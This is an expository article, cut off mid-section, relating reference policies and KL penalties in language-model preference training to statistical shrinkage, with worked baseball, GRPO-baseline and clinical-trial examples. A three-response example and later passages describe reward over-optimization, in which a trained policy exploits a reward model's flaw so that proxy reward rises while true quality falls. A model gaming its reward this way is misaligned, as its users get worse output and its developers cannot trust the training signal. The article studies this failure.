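# Choosing the reference policy in preference training: fixed, mixed and moving references as statistical shrinkage

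## How a reference policy restrains a trained model

In preference training, developers adjust a language model according to judgements about which of its responses are better. They usually turn those judgements into a numerical reward and train the model to increase its average reward. Most also add a penalty for moving away from a second model, called the reference policy and written π_ref. A policy here means a language model seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x.

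Statisticians have long used a similar method, called shrinkage, to estimate many noisy quantities at once. They pull each raw estimate toward a chosen point, called the target, which can often bring the estimates closer to the truth. Empirical Bayes methods use the data from many parallel problems to estimate both the target and the strength of the pull. Developers of language models must also choose what to pull toward, how hard to pull, and whether to revise the target during training. By convention, most pull toward the model they started from. Whether the statistical results can improve on that convention depends on what the penalty does mathematically.

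### From example responses to a reward

Before preference training, a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Developers then train it further on high-quality example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting SFT model is usually both the starting point for preference training and the reference policy.

To obtain a reward, developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. The two responses and the person's choice form a preference pair. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y), to many such pairs. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the fit as maximum likelihood,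 which means looking for the scores that make the observed preferences most probable. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the pairs don't determine the overall level of the reward for each prompt.

Several algorithms then train the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored higher than a second network predicted. It also clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, which removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow interval around 1, according to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and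 colleagues, trains the policy on stored preference pairs, without a separate reward model or fresh samples.

PPO's clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so many small updates can still move it far from where it started. The reference penalty depends on how far the policy is from the reference, however many updates it took to get there. PPO implementations normally subtract this penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it directly to the training loss. GRPO also divides each reward's deviation from the group average by the group's standard deviation. A penalty weight such as the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* is therefore relative to standardized rewards and isn't comparable to the same number in a PPO run.

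### The objective and its optimum

For all their differences, these methods aim at the same objective, or at an approximation to it:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts and over responses that the policy π produces. KL divergence is the average log-ratio between two distributions, here the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. Because the average is over responses from π, the penalty is large where π often produces text that the reference would almost never produce. The penalty strength β sets how much divergence counts against reward, and a larger β keeps π closer to the reference. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularization in such training as of 2026.

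The optimum has a closed form, and Rafailov and colleagues derive it in a few lines. Take one prompt. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β].

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the bracket is the log-ratio between π and the product π_ref exp(r/β). That product does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and call the result π*:

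π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π*.

Training reweights the reference policy by multiplying each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The log-odds between any two responses shift by the difference in their rewards divided by β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that applying this reweighting k times, each time with the last optimum as the new reference, gives the same policy as a single update at strength β/k.

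Multiplication also means that a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that language models rarely assign a token a probability of exactly zero, but that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. A response with reference probability 10⁻⁴⁰ needs a reward about 92β higher than that of a near-certain response to become equally likely. A policy's coverage is how readily it produces the best responses, and a reference with poor coverage blocks good responses through the same multiplication that blocks bad ones.

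Nobody computes π* for a real model, because nobody can enumerate all responses. PPO and GRPO approach it by sampling. DPO rearranges the formula so that the reward appears as β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituted into the Bradley–Terry model, the unknown Z(x) cancels, since it is the same for both responses in a pair. The remaining loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

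−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that produced the preference pairs as π_ref when it is available. Otherwise, they fit π_ref to the preferred responses in the dataset, so they estimate the shrinkage target from the same data that later moves the policy away from it.

### A case with three responses

A small example shows what the penalty can and cannot do. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is bland, B is good, and C is bad but exploits a flaw in the reward model. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The proxy reward, the imperfect reward that training optimizes, is 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. The gold reward, which is treated as true when scoring the result, is 0, 1 and −2. The two rewards differ only on C, which the reference almost never produces. The formula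 for π* gives the following exact optima.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | −0.86 | 2.21 |

As β falls, the proxy reward rises in every row. The gold reward rises at first, because probability moves from A to B, and peaks at about 0.32 near β = 1.9. Past that point, the growth of C lowers the gold reward more than the growth of B raises it, and at β = 0.5 the trained policy is far worse than the reference it started from. Over-optimization is the stage where the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls, a pattern researchers have also measured in language models. Lambert writes that in practice it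 can look like repeated text, sudden changes of language, a flood of special characters, or mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but wildly wrong.

As 1/β increases, the expected proxy reward grows at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy under the current policy. Variance is never negative, so the expected proxy reward cannot fall. The expected gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and gold under the current policy. At the reference, this covariance is about 0.14 because C is too rare to affect it much. Over-optimization begins when C becomes common enough to make the covariance negative. A developer who sees only the proxy cannot detect this from the training curve.

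If the reference gives C probability 0.001 instead of 0.01 and gives the difference to B, the expected gold reward rises from 0.23 to about 0.50 at β = 1, and from −0.86 to about 0.42 at β = 0.5. Both rewards and the penalty strengths are unchanged, so all of the improvement comes from the reference assigning less probability to the response that the reward model misjudges. A developer can rely on this only when the reference happens to avoid such responses. There is some reason to expect this of an SFT model, because the preference pairs usually come from its own responses, and Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty partly as a way to stay where the reward model is accurate.

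The penalty does not correct the error in the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains this with an equivalent problem, in which training maximizes the reward subject to a ceiling on the KL divergence. A lower ceiling allows fewer policies, but training still maximizes the same faulty reward among them. In the example, C keeps its proxy score of 3 at every β. The paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and adds that some recent large-scale recipes omit it.

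### Reading the optimum as Bayes' rule

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior. On this reading, training amounts to variational inference, the standard technique of searching a family of tractable distributions for the one closest to a posterior.

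Without a penalty, a policy that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They argue that this collapse would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every response. On this view, the penalty keeps the model a distribution over varied text, in addition to guarding against a faulty reward.

In some cases the Bayesian reading is literal. Korbak and colleagues attach to each response a yes-or-no variable that equals "yes" with probability exp(r), which requires a reward that is never positive. Let r be the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and set β = 1. Then π* is the reference's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A flat ban on curse words works the same way, giving any response that contains a curse word probability zero and leaving the relative probabilities of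 the rest unchanged.

On this reading, training can fail in two ways. A developer can specify the wrong posterior, or specify the right one and approximate it badly. In the three-response example, the gold reward collapses because the posterior is wrongly specified. Every row of the table is an exact optimum, so a better optimizer would only reach −0.86 more reliably.

Most rewards, however, are not log-probabilities of any event. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores responses on an arbitrary scale, and r/β is not the log-likelihood of observed data. The observed data in preference training are the preference pairs, and their likelihood was already used to fit the reward model. The prior also differs from the one in ordinary Bayesian inference, which describes uncertainty about an unknown parameter and gives way to a posterior that tightens around the parameter's true value as data accumulate.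 Here the prior is a distribution over responses, and no single response is the true one. Two reward models with identical scores tilt the reference by the same amount, even if one was fitted to a hundred comparisons and the other to a million.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, restates the optimum more carefully as a generalized Bayes update, with exp(r/β) as a "pseudo-likelihood". Before this update was applied to language models, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, had already replaced the negative log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function chosen by the analyst, so that the posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−loss). Setting the loss to −r/β gives π*. Their framework updates beliefs about an unknown quantity, such as the median of a population, using a loss that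 depends on observations from that population. Fan uses the same algebra, but the distribution is over responses instead of an unknown quantity.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that an update using a loss in place of a likelihood agrees with ordinary Bayes only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. In every other case, they argue, the "prior" is a baseline rule, meaning a default that the decision maker is penalized for departing from. A reference policy fits that description rather well. They also give a reason to measure the departure by KL divergence, which is the only member of a broad family of divergences that adds up across independent subproblems. What the policy learns on one prompt therefore need not affect an unrelated one. A likelihood would also fix the scale of the update.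 Without one, β becomes part of the decision problem, and the analyst has to choose and justify it.

Their result about the normalizing constant matters most for choosing a reference. Empirical Bayes compares priors by marginal likelihood, the probability a prior gives to the observed data once the unknowns are averaged out. In the formula for π*, the constant Z(x) sits where the marginal likelihood would be. McAlinn and Takanashi show that such a constant is not evidence outside the likelihood case, because a shift in the loss can change it while the update stays the same. A larger Z(x) is therefore not a reason to prefer a reference. For example, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies Z(x) by a factor but leaves π* unchanged.

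If two references share one reward function, the shift cancels and the comparison has a definite answer, but that answer can be wrong. At β = 1 in the three-response example, Z is 1.69 for the reference that gives C a probability of 0.01 and 1.53 for the one that gives it 0.001. The reference with the larger Z produces the worse trained policy, which earns less than half the gold reward. Z measures how well a reference already agrees with the proxy, and the reference that maximizes it would put all its probability on C.

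In Bayesian terms, DPO has a likelihood but no prior over the policy's parameters. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed preferences, and Rafailov and colleagues describe training as a single maximum-likelihood problem. π_ref enters that likelihood as a fixed part of the formula for the reward, not as a prior.

### The link to shrinkage

The resemblance to shrinkage is closest in the parameters of the model, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Write them as θ, and let θ_ref be their values in the reference policy. When θ is close to θ_ref, the KL divergence has a simple form:

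KL(π_θ‖π_ref) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_ref)ᵀ F (θ − θ_ref)

The matrix F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in each direction of θ alters the distribution of responses. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) uses this expansion to define F, and *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) gives the short derivation. The divergence and its slope are both zero when the two sets of parameters coincide, and its matrix of second derivatives there is F, so the expansion begins with the quadratic term.

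Suppose that the expected reward is also quadratic near the reference, with a peak at θ̂ and curvature H, so that it equals a constant minus ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂). At the optimum the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty, which gives H(θ̂ − θ) = βF(θ − θ_ref). Solving for θ yields

θ* = (H + βF)⁻¹ (Hθ̂ + βFθ_ref).

This is a matrix-weighted average of the parameters that maximize the reward and the parameters of the reference. With a single parameter, H = 3, F = 1 and β = 1, the optimum lies a quarter of the way from the reward's peak to the reference. Raising β to 3 moves it to the midpoint. With many parameters, the model stays near the reference in directions that greatly change its responses, where F is large, but can move almost freely in directions that hardly affect them.

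Bayesian linear regression produces the same expression. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) explains that the Bayesian estimate averages the least-squares coefficients and the prior coefficients, weighted by the precision (inverse variance) of the data and the prior, respectively. Ridge regression, a common remedy for unstable estimates, is the special case in which the prior mean is zero and the pull toward it is equal in all directions. In the formula for θ*, the reward's curvature H replaces the data's precision, and βF replaces the prior's.

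The algebra is identical under these assumptions, but the weights mean different things. In regression, the precision of the data grows with the number of observations, so the estimate relies less on the prior. H, by contrast, measures only how steeply the reward falls away from its peak. A reward model fitted to a few careless judgements can have a steep peak in the wrong place, and the formula will still give that peak a large weight.

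The quadratic form is also accurate only near the reference. In the three-response example, 1/β can serve as the single parameter that moves the policy away from the reference. The Fisher information at the reference is then the variance of the proxy reward under the reference policy, about 0.28. At β = 2, the quadratic formula gives a divergence of 0.035 against a true value of 0.049, a tolerable error. At β = 0.5, it gives 0.56 against 2.21. The approximation therefore fails at small β, where over-optimization is worst. The proxy reward in this example also has no peak at any finite value of the parameter, because each further step toward C raises it slightly, so there is no θ̂ to average with the reference.

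Where the average does hold, β still has to be chosen. In a regression with a known noise level and a known prior variance, those two values fix the weights of the average in advance. The objective here does not tie β to how noisy the reward is, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian account offers limited guidance on such settings.

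## Eighteen batting averages: what to shrink toward and how far

The best-known demonstration of shrinkage uses baseball. A batting average is the share of a player's at-bats, or official attempts to hit the ball, that end in a hit. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, took 18 major league players who each had 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of the season. They treated the later averages, most of which cover several hundred at-bats, as the truth.

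The theory was then almost twenty years old. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, had proved that another estimator always has a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, but few people used the result. The statistician John Tukey had said in 1972 that the savings would not exceed ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris replied with three worked examples, which they say were the only ones they considered. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme player to be a hard case for the method.

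### The predictions

Efron and Morris first converted the averages to a scale on which the random error in each player's record has a standard deviation of about 1. They then moved each player's value 79.1 percent of the way toward the mean of all 18, leaving about a fifth of any early lead or deficit. Some of the results, converted back to batting averages, were as follows.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
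|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Santo | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.269 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.200 |

Across all 18 players, the squared errors total 0.0754 for the raw averages and 0.0216 for the shrunken estimates. On the converted scale, the totals are 17.56 and 5.01, a ratio of 3.5. Shrinkage brought the estimate closer to the truth for 15 players. Clemente was one of the three exceptions, with a raw average 0.054 too high and a shrunken estimate 0.056 too low.

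Most of the improvement came from the target. Predicting 0.265, the mean of the early averages, for every player would have given a total squared error of 0.0243. Using the players' individual records as well reduced that only to 0.0216.

### Why any fixed target helps

The general result concerns k raw estimates X₁, …, X_k. Each Xᵢ follows a normal distribution around an unknown true value θᵢ, with variance 1. The statistician chooses a target μᵢ for each before seeing the data. The James–Stein estimator is

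θ̂ᵢ = μᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(Xᵢ − μᵢ), where S = Σ(Xᵢ − μᵢ)².

The fraction (k − 2)/S is the pull toward the target. The risk of an estimator is its expected total squared error, which is exactly k for the raw estimates. For their own estimator, James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, derived

risk = k − (k − 2)² E[1/(k − 2 + 2K)],

where K is a Poisson variable with mean D/2, and D = Σ(θᵢ − μᵢ)² is the squared distance from the target to the truth. Efron and Morris use a simpler upper bound:

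risk ≤ k − (k − 2)²/(k − 2 + D).

With at least three means, the bound is below k for every D, so shrinking toward any fixed target has lower risk than not shrinking. With 18 means, the risk is 2 if the target is exactly right, compared with 18 without shrinkage. It is at most 10.5 if each true value lies one standard deviation from its target and at most 15.1 if each lies two away. At ten standard deviations, the bound is 17.9 and almost no gain remains.

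A target chosen without knowing the true values can help because random error makes the raw estimates lie farther from any fixed target, on average, than the true values do (S averages D + k). Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012) explain this geometrically. They treat the k true values as one point in k-dimensional space and the k raw estimates as another, then draw the ball whose diameter runs from the target to the true point. If the raw point lies outside this ball, a small enough step toward the target brings it closer to the truth. The probability that it lies outside is always above one half and, under mild conditions, approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. With many dimensions, nearly all of the random error is perpendicular to the line between target and truth, and a step toward the target removes some of it.

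The step must also have the right length. If a constant b replaces k − 2 in the estimator, the risk becomes k − (2b(k − 2) − b²) E[1/S]. The risk is below k for any b between 0 and 2(k − 2), and lowest at b = k − 2. With one or two means, no positive b lowers the risk below k. James and Stein confirm that in those cases no estimator improves on the raw estimates for all values of the true means.

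The baseball data make it easy to test bad targets. If the statistician picks one batting average in advance as the target for all 18 players, the formula gives these results on the converted scale.

| Fixed target | Pull toward it | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 81% | 5.6 |
| 0.400 | 18% | 14.6 |
| 0.800 | 1.5% | 17.2 |
| No shrinkage | 0 | 17.6 |

Shrinking toward 0.400 or 0.800 does no harm, even though no player in the sample hit 0.400 over the rest of the season and no professional hits 0.800. This is because S grows with the distance between the data and the target, which weakens the pull. With a target of 0.400 and the pull kept at 79 percent, the total error would have been about 47, well over twice the error without shrinkage.

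Preference training with a fixed penalty strength β has nothing that corresponds to S. In the quadratic approximation, the weights on the reward's peak and the reference stay the same however far apart those two points are. The James–Stein guarantee therefore does not carry over to a fixed reference policy with a fixed β, even where the weighted-average formula does.

### Estimating the target and the pull

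Efron and Morris took 0.265 from the data rather than choosing it in advance, and used the same 18 averages to calculate how far to shrink each one toward it. This is empirical Bayes reasoning, which Herbert Robbins set out in 1956. James and Stein had argued without any prior, which is why Efron and Hastie call the Bayesian motivation anachronistic in *Computer Age Statistical Inference*. They credit Efron and Morris with emphasizing it in the early 1970s. In 1973, Efron and Morris used it to argue that Stein's rule is good in its own right, not only better than the raw estimates.

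Suppose that the true values θᵢ are themselves draws from a normal prior with mean M and variance A. If M and A were known, the posterior mean would weight the observation and the prior mean by their precisions, 1 and 1/A:

E[θᵢ | Xᵢ] = M + (1 − B)(Xᵢ − M), where B = 1/(1 + A).

B is how strongly we pull each estimate toward the target. It is near 1 when the true values hardly differ and near 0 when they differ by much more than the random error.

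A single observation cannot reveal M or A, but 18 together can. Once the unknown θᵢ are averaged out, each Xᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean M and variance 1 + A. The sample mean X̄ therefore estimates M. The sum V = Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)² is 1 + A times a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and the reciprocal of such a variable averages 1/(k − 3). So (k − 3)/V is an unbiased estimate of B, and the estimator becomes

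θ̂ᵢ = X̄ + (1 − (k − 3)/V)(Xᵢ − X̄).

For the players, V is about 19, which gives a pull of 15/19, or 0.79. If all 18 had been equally good, V would have averaged 17. The early averages were hardly more spread out than luck alone would make them, which is why the pull is strong. The implied standard deviation of true ability is about 0.034 in batting average, roughly half that of the random error. The averages for the rest of the season had a standard deviation of about 0.037, which also includes some random error.

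Here we can estimate the prior from the data, because the Xᵢ are observations with a known likelihood. A prior with the wrong mean or spread gives them a lower marginal likelihood. McAlinn and Takanashi showed that the constant Z(x) in preference training cannot be interpreted as a marginal likelihood.

If the pull (k − 2)/S is above 1, the estimator moves the raw estimates past the target. Capping the pull at 1 prevents this and lowers the risk for every set of true values.

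Under this model, the expected total squared error is k(1 − B) when M and A are known. Estimating A adds 2B and estimating M adds another B, so estimating the prior adds at most 3 to the expected error, however many means there are. In Efron and Hastie's example with 20 means and A = 1, the expected error is 20 for the raw estimates, 10 with the true prior and 11.5 with the estimated prior.

A fixed target can still do better than an estimated one if it is close enough to the true mean. When the target is estimated, the bound on the risk becomes k − (k − 3)²/(k − 3 + Σ(θᵢ − θ̄)²), where θ̄ is the mean of the true values. For the baseball players this is about 7.1, against 6.2 for a fixed target placed exactly at θ̄. By these bounds, a fixed target would have been at least as good as the estimated one if it was within about 0.021 of the true overall mean, and worse if it was further away.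 The penalty for estimation is larger for a more elaborate target, because each further coefficient estimated from the data lowers the constant k − 3 by one. A target with 18 free coefficients could reproduce the 18 raw averages exactly, so shrinking toward it would have no effect.

The amount of shrinkage can also differ from one case to the next. Efron and Morris estimated the prevalence of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, using blood samples from 5,171 people. Some cities had more samples than others, so their rates were more precise. The rates measured each city's departure from the expected level, so Efron and Morris shrank them toward zero. One city had an observed rate of 0.293 with a standard error of 0.304, and its estimate shrank to 0.035. Another had a rate of 0.214 with a standard error of only 0.039, and its estimate shrank only to 0.192, so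 the two cities changed places in the ranking. A single β for every prompt does not distinguish prompts on which the reward model is reliable from prompts on which it is unreliable.

### Protecting the unusual player

The James–Stein guarantee covers the expected total squared error, so the estimates for individual players can still get worse. With k means, the expected squared error for one of them can be about k/4 times that of its raw estimate. Efron and Hastie simulated 1,000 early seasons of 90 at-bats for the same 18 players, taking each player's average for the rest of 1970 as his true ability. Shrinkage reduced the total mean squared error from 0.0384 to 0.0235, but increased the error for four players, the two best and the two worst. For Clemente, all 1,000 shrunken estimates fell below his true average of 0.346, and the typical error rose from 0.049 to 0.077.

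In 1972 Efron and Morris proposed a compromise, the limited-translation estimator. It follows the James–Stein rule but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from the player's raw average. One version keeps 80 percent of the expected reduction in error and, with 18 players, caps the movement at 0.68 standard deviations. The full rule moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56. Under the cap his estimate becomes 0.351, close to the 0.346 he achieved. The largest possible risk for any single player falls from 4.60 to 1.52, where 1 is the risk of a raw average.

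In the actual season, however, the cap raised the worst error. Thurman Munson started at 0.178 and went on to hit 0.316. The full rule raised his estimate to 0.244, while the capped version raised it only to 0.218. The total squared error was about 5.8 with this cap, 5.0 with the full rule, and about 4.5 with a looser cap that keeps 90 percent of the expected reduction in error. A cap helps when a player's extreme record reflects his ability, but increases the error when the record was mostly luck.

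Limited translation restricts how far the target may override the data, whereas the usual limits in preference training, such as a ceiling on KL divergence, restrict how far the policy may move from the reference, whatever the reward. A rule for language models comparable to limited translation would cap how much the reference could outweigh a clear preference in the reward.

Better information about who belongs in the group would make a cap less necessary. Clemente had led the league in earlier years, and Efron and Hastie remark that a baseball fan would never have pooled him with 17 ordinary hitters. They call the choice of "which others" to learn from a key question. Medical statisticians face a harder form of this question when they borrow patient data from earlier trials whose results may conflict with the new data.

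### Picking the highest estimate

Statisticians often want only the best of many candidates. The largest few estimates are likely to exceed their true values substantially, because good luck helped to make them the largest (Efron 2011, *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*). In the baseball data, the three highest early averages had a mean of 0.378, but the same three players hit 0.307 over the rest of the season.

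Tweedie's formula corrects for this without any assumption about the shape of the prior. Let z be an observation with a normal error of variance 1 around its true value μ, and let p(z) be the density of all such observations, with the unknown true values averaged out. Then

E[μ | z] = z + d/dz log p(z).

The proof starts from the density p(z), which is the integral of φ(z − μ)g(μ) over μ, where φ is the standard normal density and g is the prior. Differentiating with respect to z multiplies the integrand by (μ − z), so p′(z) = p(z)(E[μ | z] − z). Dividing by p(z) gives the formula.

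If the prior is normal with mean M and variance A, the slope of log p(z) is −(z − M)/(1 + A), and the formula reduces to the posterior mean used for the baseball estimates. For other priors, we can estimate p from a histogram of all the observations. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists do this to estimate the true size of the strongest effects after testing very many genetic variants.

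A correct posterior mean needs no further adjustment when someone picks the largest estimate, because it already takes account of all the data, including which estimate came out highest. Under the normal model for the 18 players, the leader after 45 at-bats should on average bat about 0.135 above the overall mean but have a true ability only about 0.028 above it. The leader's raw average therefore overstates his ability by about 0.107, while the posterior mean is right on average. Clemente's 0.400 was 0.135 above the mean, as one would expect of the luckiest of 18 fairly similar players. The evidence that he was exceptional came from other seasons, not from these 45 at-bats.

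The argument depends on the prior being right for the whole group before anyone picks from it. If the prior is estimated, its errors carry over to the selected case. These errors tend to be largest in the tails, where few observations are available to estimate the slope of log p. Statisticians still discuss how far the Bayesian immunity to selection extends, and García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, lists work on the question from 1994 onward. Reward models raise the same problem, because training selects for the responses with the highest scores.

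### Shrinking the baseline in GRPO

*EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of shrinkage to training language models on mathematics problems, where a response earns a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The baseline in GRPO is the mean reward of a group of G responses. It is an estimate of the model's success rate on the problem, and it is very noisy when G is four.

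Empirical Bayes Policy Optimization (EBPO) replaces it with

baseline = (1 − s) × group mean + s × global mean, where s = (σ²/G)/(σ²/G + τ²).

The global mean is a running average of rewards over all the problems seen so far, σ² is the variance of individual rewards, and τ² is the variance of success rates between problems. The fraction s has the same form as B for the baseball players. If σ² is 0.25 and τ² is 0.0625, the estimate moves one half of the way toward the global mean with four responses per problem and one ninth of the way with 32.

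The algorithm approximates both variances. It computes σ² from all rewards together, so the estimate includes some of the variation between problems and makes the pull too strong. It computes τ² from the observed group means, which contain sampling noise, and this makes the pull too weak. Han and colleagues accept the second error because subtracting the noise could produce a negative variance.

Han and colleagues also see a benefit when every response in a group fails. GRPO's baseline is then zero, every response matches it, and the group contributes nothing to the update. Under EBPO the baseline stays above zero, so each failure counts as worse than expected, and more so when the model usually succeeds on other problems. They call the resulting gradient informative, but it is informative only if the model sometimes solves the problem. If the model can never solve it, every possible response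 receives the same penalty, and the update averages out to zero because the probabilities must sum to one.

The experiments compare EBPO with GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. The average percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, were as follows.

| Responses per problem | EBPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 54.3 |
| 16 | 64.6 | 63.2 |
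| 32 | 62.4 | 62.9 |

The advantage disappears as groups grow, as expected if it comes from shrinking a noisy mean. But GRPO did worse with eight responses than with four, which the theory does not predict. Han and colleagues averaged each score over 32 evaluations of the trained model, which reduces evaluation noise but not variation between training runs, so the 11-point lead at G = 8 may be partly chance. With four responses per problem, the gains over GRPO were also smaller on the other two models, at 1.0 points for LLaMA3.1-8B and 1.5 for Qwen3-14B.

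Much of the gain seems to depend on the choice of "others". In the runs above, the training problems were sorted by topic. When Han and colleagues shuffled them, EBPO's average with four responses fell from 64.4 to 60.0 on Qwen3-8B and from 61.4 to 59.9 on Qwen3-14B, close to GRPO's results on sorted problems. They explain that a global mean over unrelated topics is a poor target for any one problem. This explanation fits the lesson of Clemente, but it doesn't quite fit the algorithm, whose running average gives every past reward equal weight. That average would adapt more and more slowly to each new topic and lag behind as the model improved.

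EBPO shrinks its baseline toward a single number, an average success rate. It takes the reference policy as given, and every method compared uses a KL penalty of β = 0.001. Changing the baseline mainly affects how noisy the updates are, whereas changing π_ref would alter the policy that training aims for. The experiments do not measure over-optimization, since they report no gold reward separate from the answer check that training optimizes.

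## Control groups borrowed from earlier trials: when the prior is wrong

Deciding which "others" to learn from is harder when they are patients in trials that ended years ago. A clinical trial usually compares patients given a new treatment with a control group given a placebo or the standard treatment. For a rare disease, or a trial in children, there may be too few patients to fill both groups. Earlier trials have often followed similar patients on the same placebo, and statisticians can use those records in place of some new controls. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues note in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information* (2014) that this saves money and time, makes recruitment easier and may be more ethical.

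Schmidli and Weber (2018) describe a trial of secukinumab, an antibody, for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The traditional design would give the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to another 24. Eight similar trials of other drugs had already recorded how patients respond to placebo. Data from those trials could replace some of the 24 placebo patients, and how many depends on how much placebo response varies between trials.

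### A prior estimated from earlier trials

*Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (Neuenschwander et al., 2010) describes the meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) method. Let θ₁, …, θ_J be the log-odds of a response on placebo in J earlier trials, and θ* the log-odds in the new one. The model treats all of them as draws from one normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The statistician fits μ and τ to the earlier trials and then derives the MAP prior, which is the distribution of θ* before any new patient has a result. The model assumes exchangeability, meaning that nobody has a reason in advance to expect the new placebo rate to be higher or lower than the others.

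Statisticians express the strength of such a prior as an effective sample size, the number of new patients who would provide the same information. Suppose each of the eight earlier trials had 60 placebo patients, about 25 percent of whom responded. On the log-odds scale, one patient's result has a variance of about 5.33, so the MAP prior has variance τ² + (τ² + 5.33/60)/8. If τ is 0, the effective sample size is 480, the full number of old patients. If τ is 0.3, so that about two thirds of trials have placebo rates between 20 and 31 percent, it falls to 47. If τ is 0.6, it is 13, about half of the planned placebo group. Even with unlimited patients in each old trial, the effective sample size at τ = 0.3 would rise only from 47 to 53.

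The MAP prior has no simple formula, so Schmidli and colleagues approximate it with a mixture of two or three standard distributions. They apply it to an early-stage trial with historical controls from four studies. They also show that, if the trials are exchangeable, combining this prior with the new data gives the same answer as one joint analysis of all the trials, so each patient from the earlier trials is counted exactly once.

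### What happens when old and new controls differ

Control patients from an earlier trial may differ from those in the new one, because standards of care change and the two trials may admit different kinds of patients. Prior-data conflict occurs when the new data are very improbable under the prior. In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration asks sponsors to simulate such conflicts before the trial begins.

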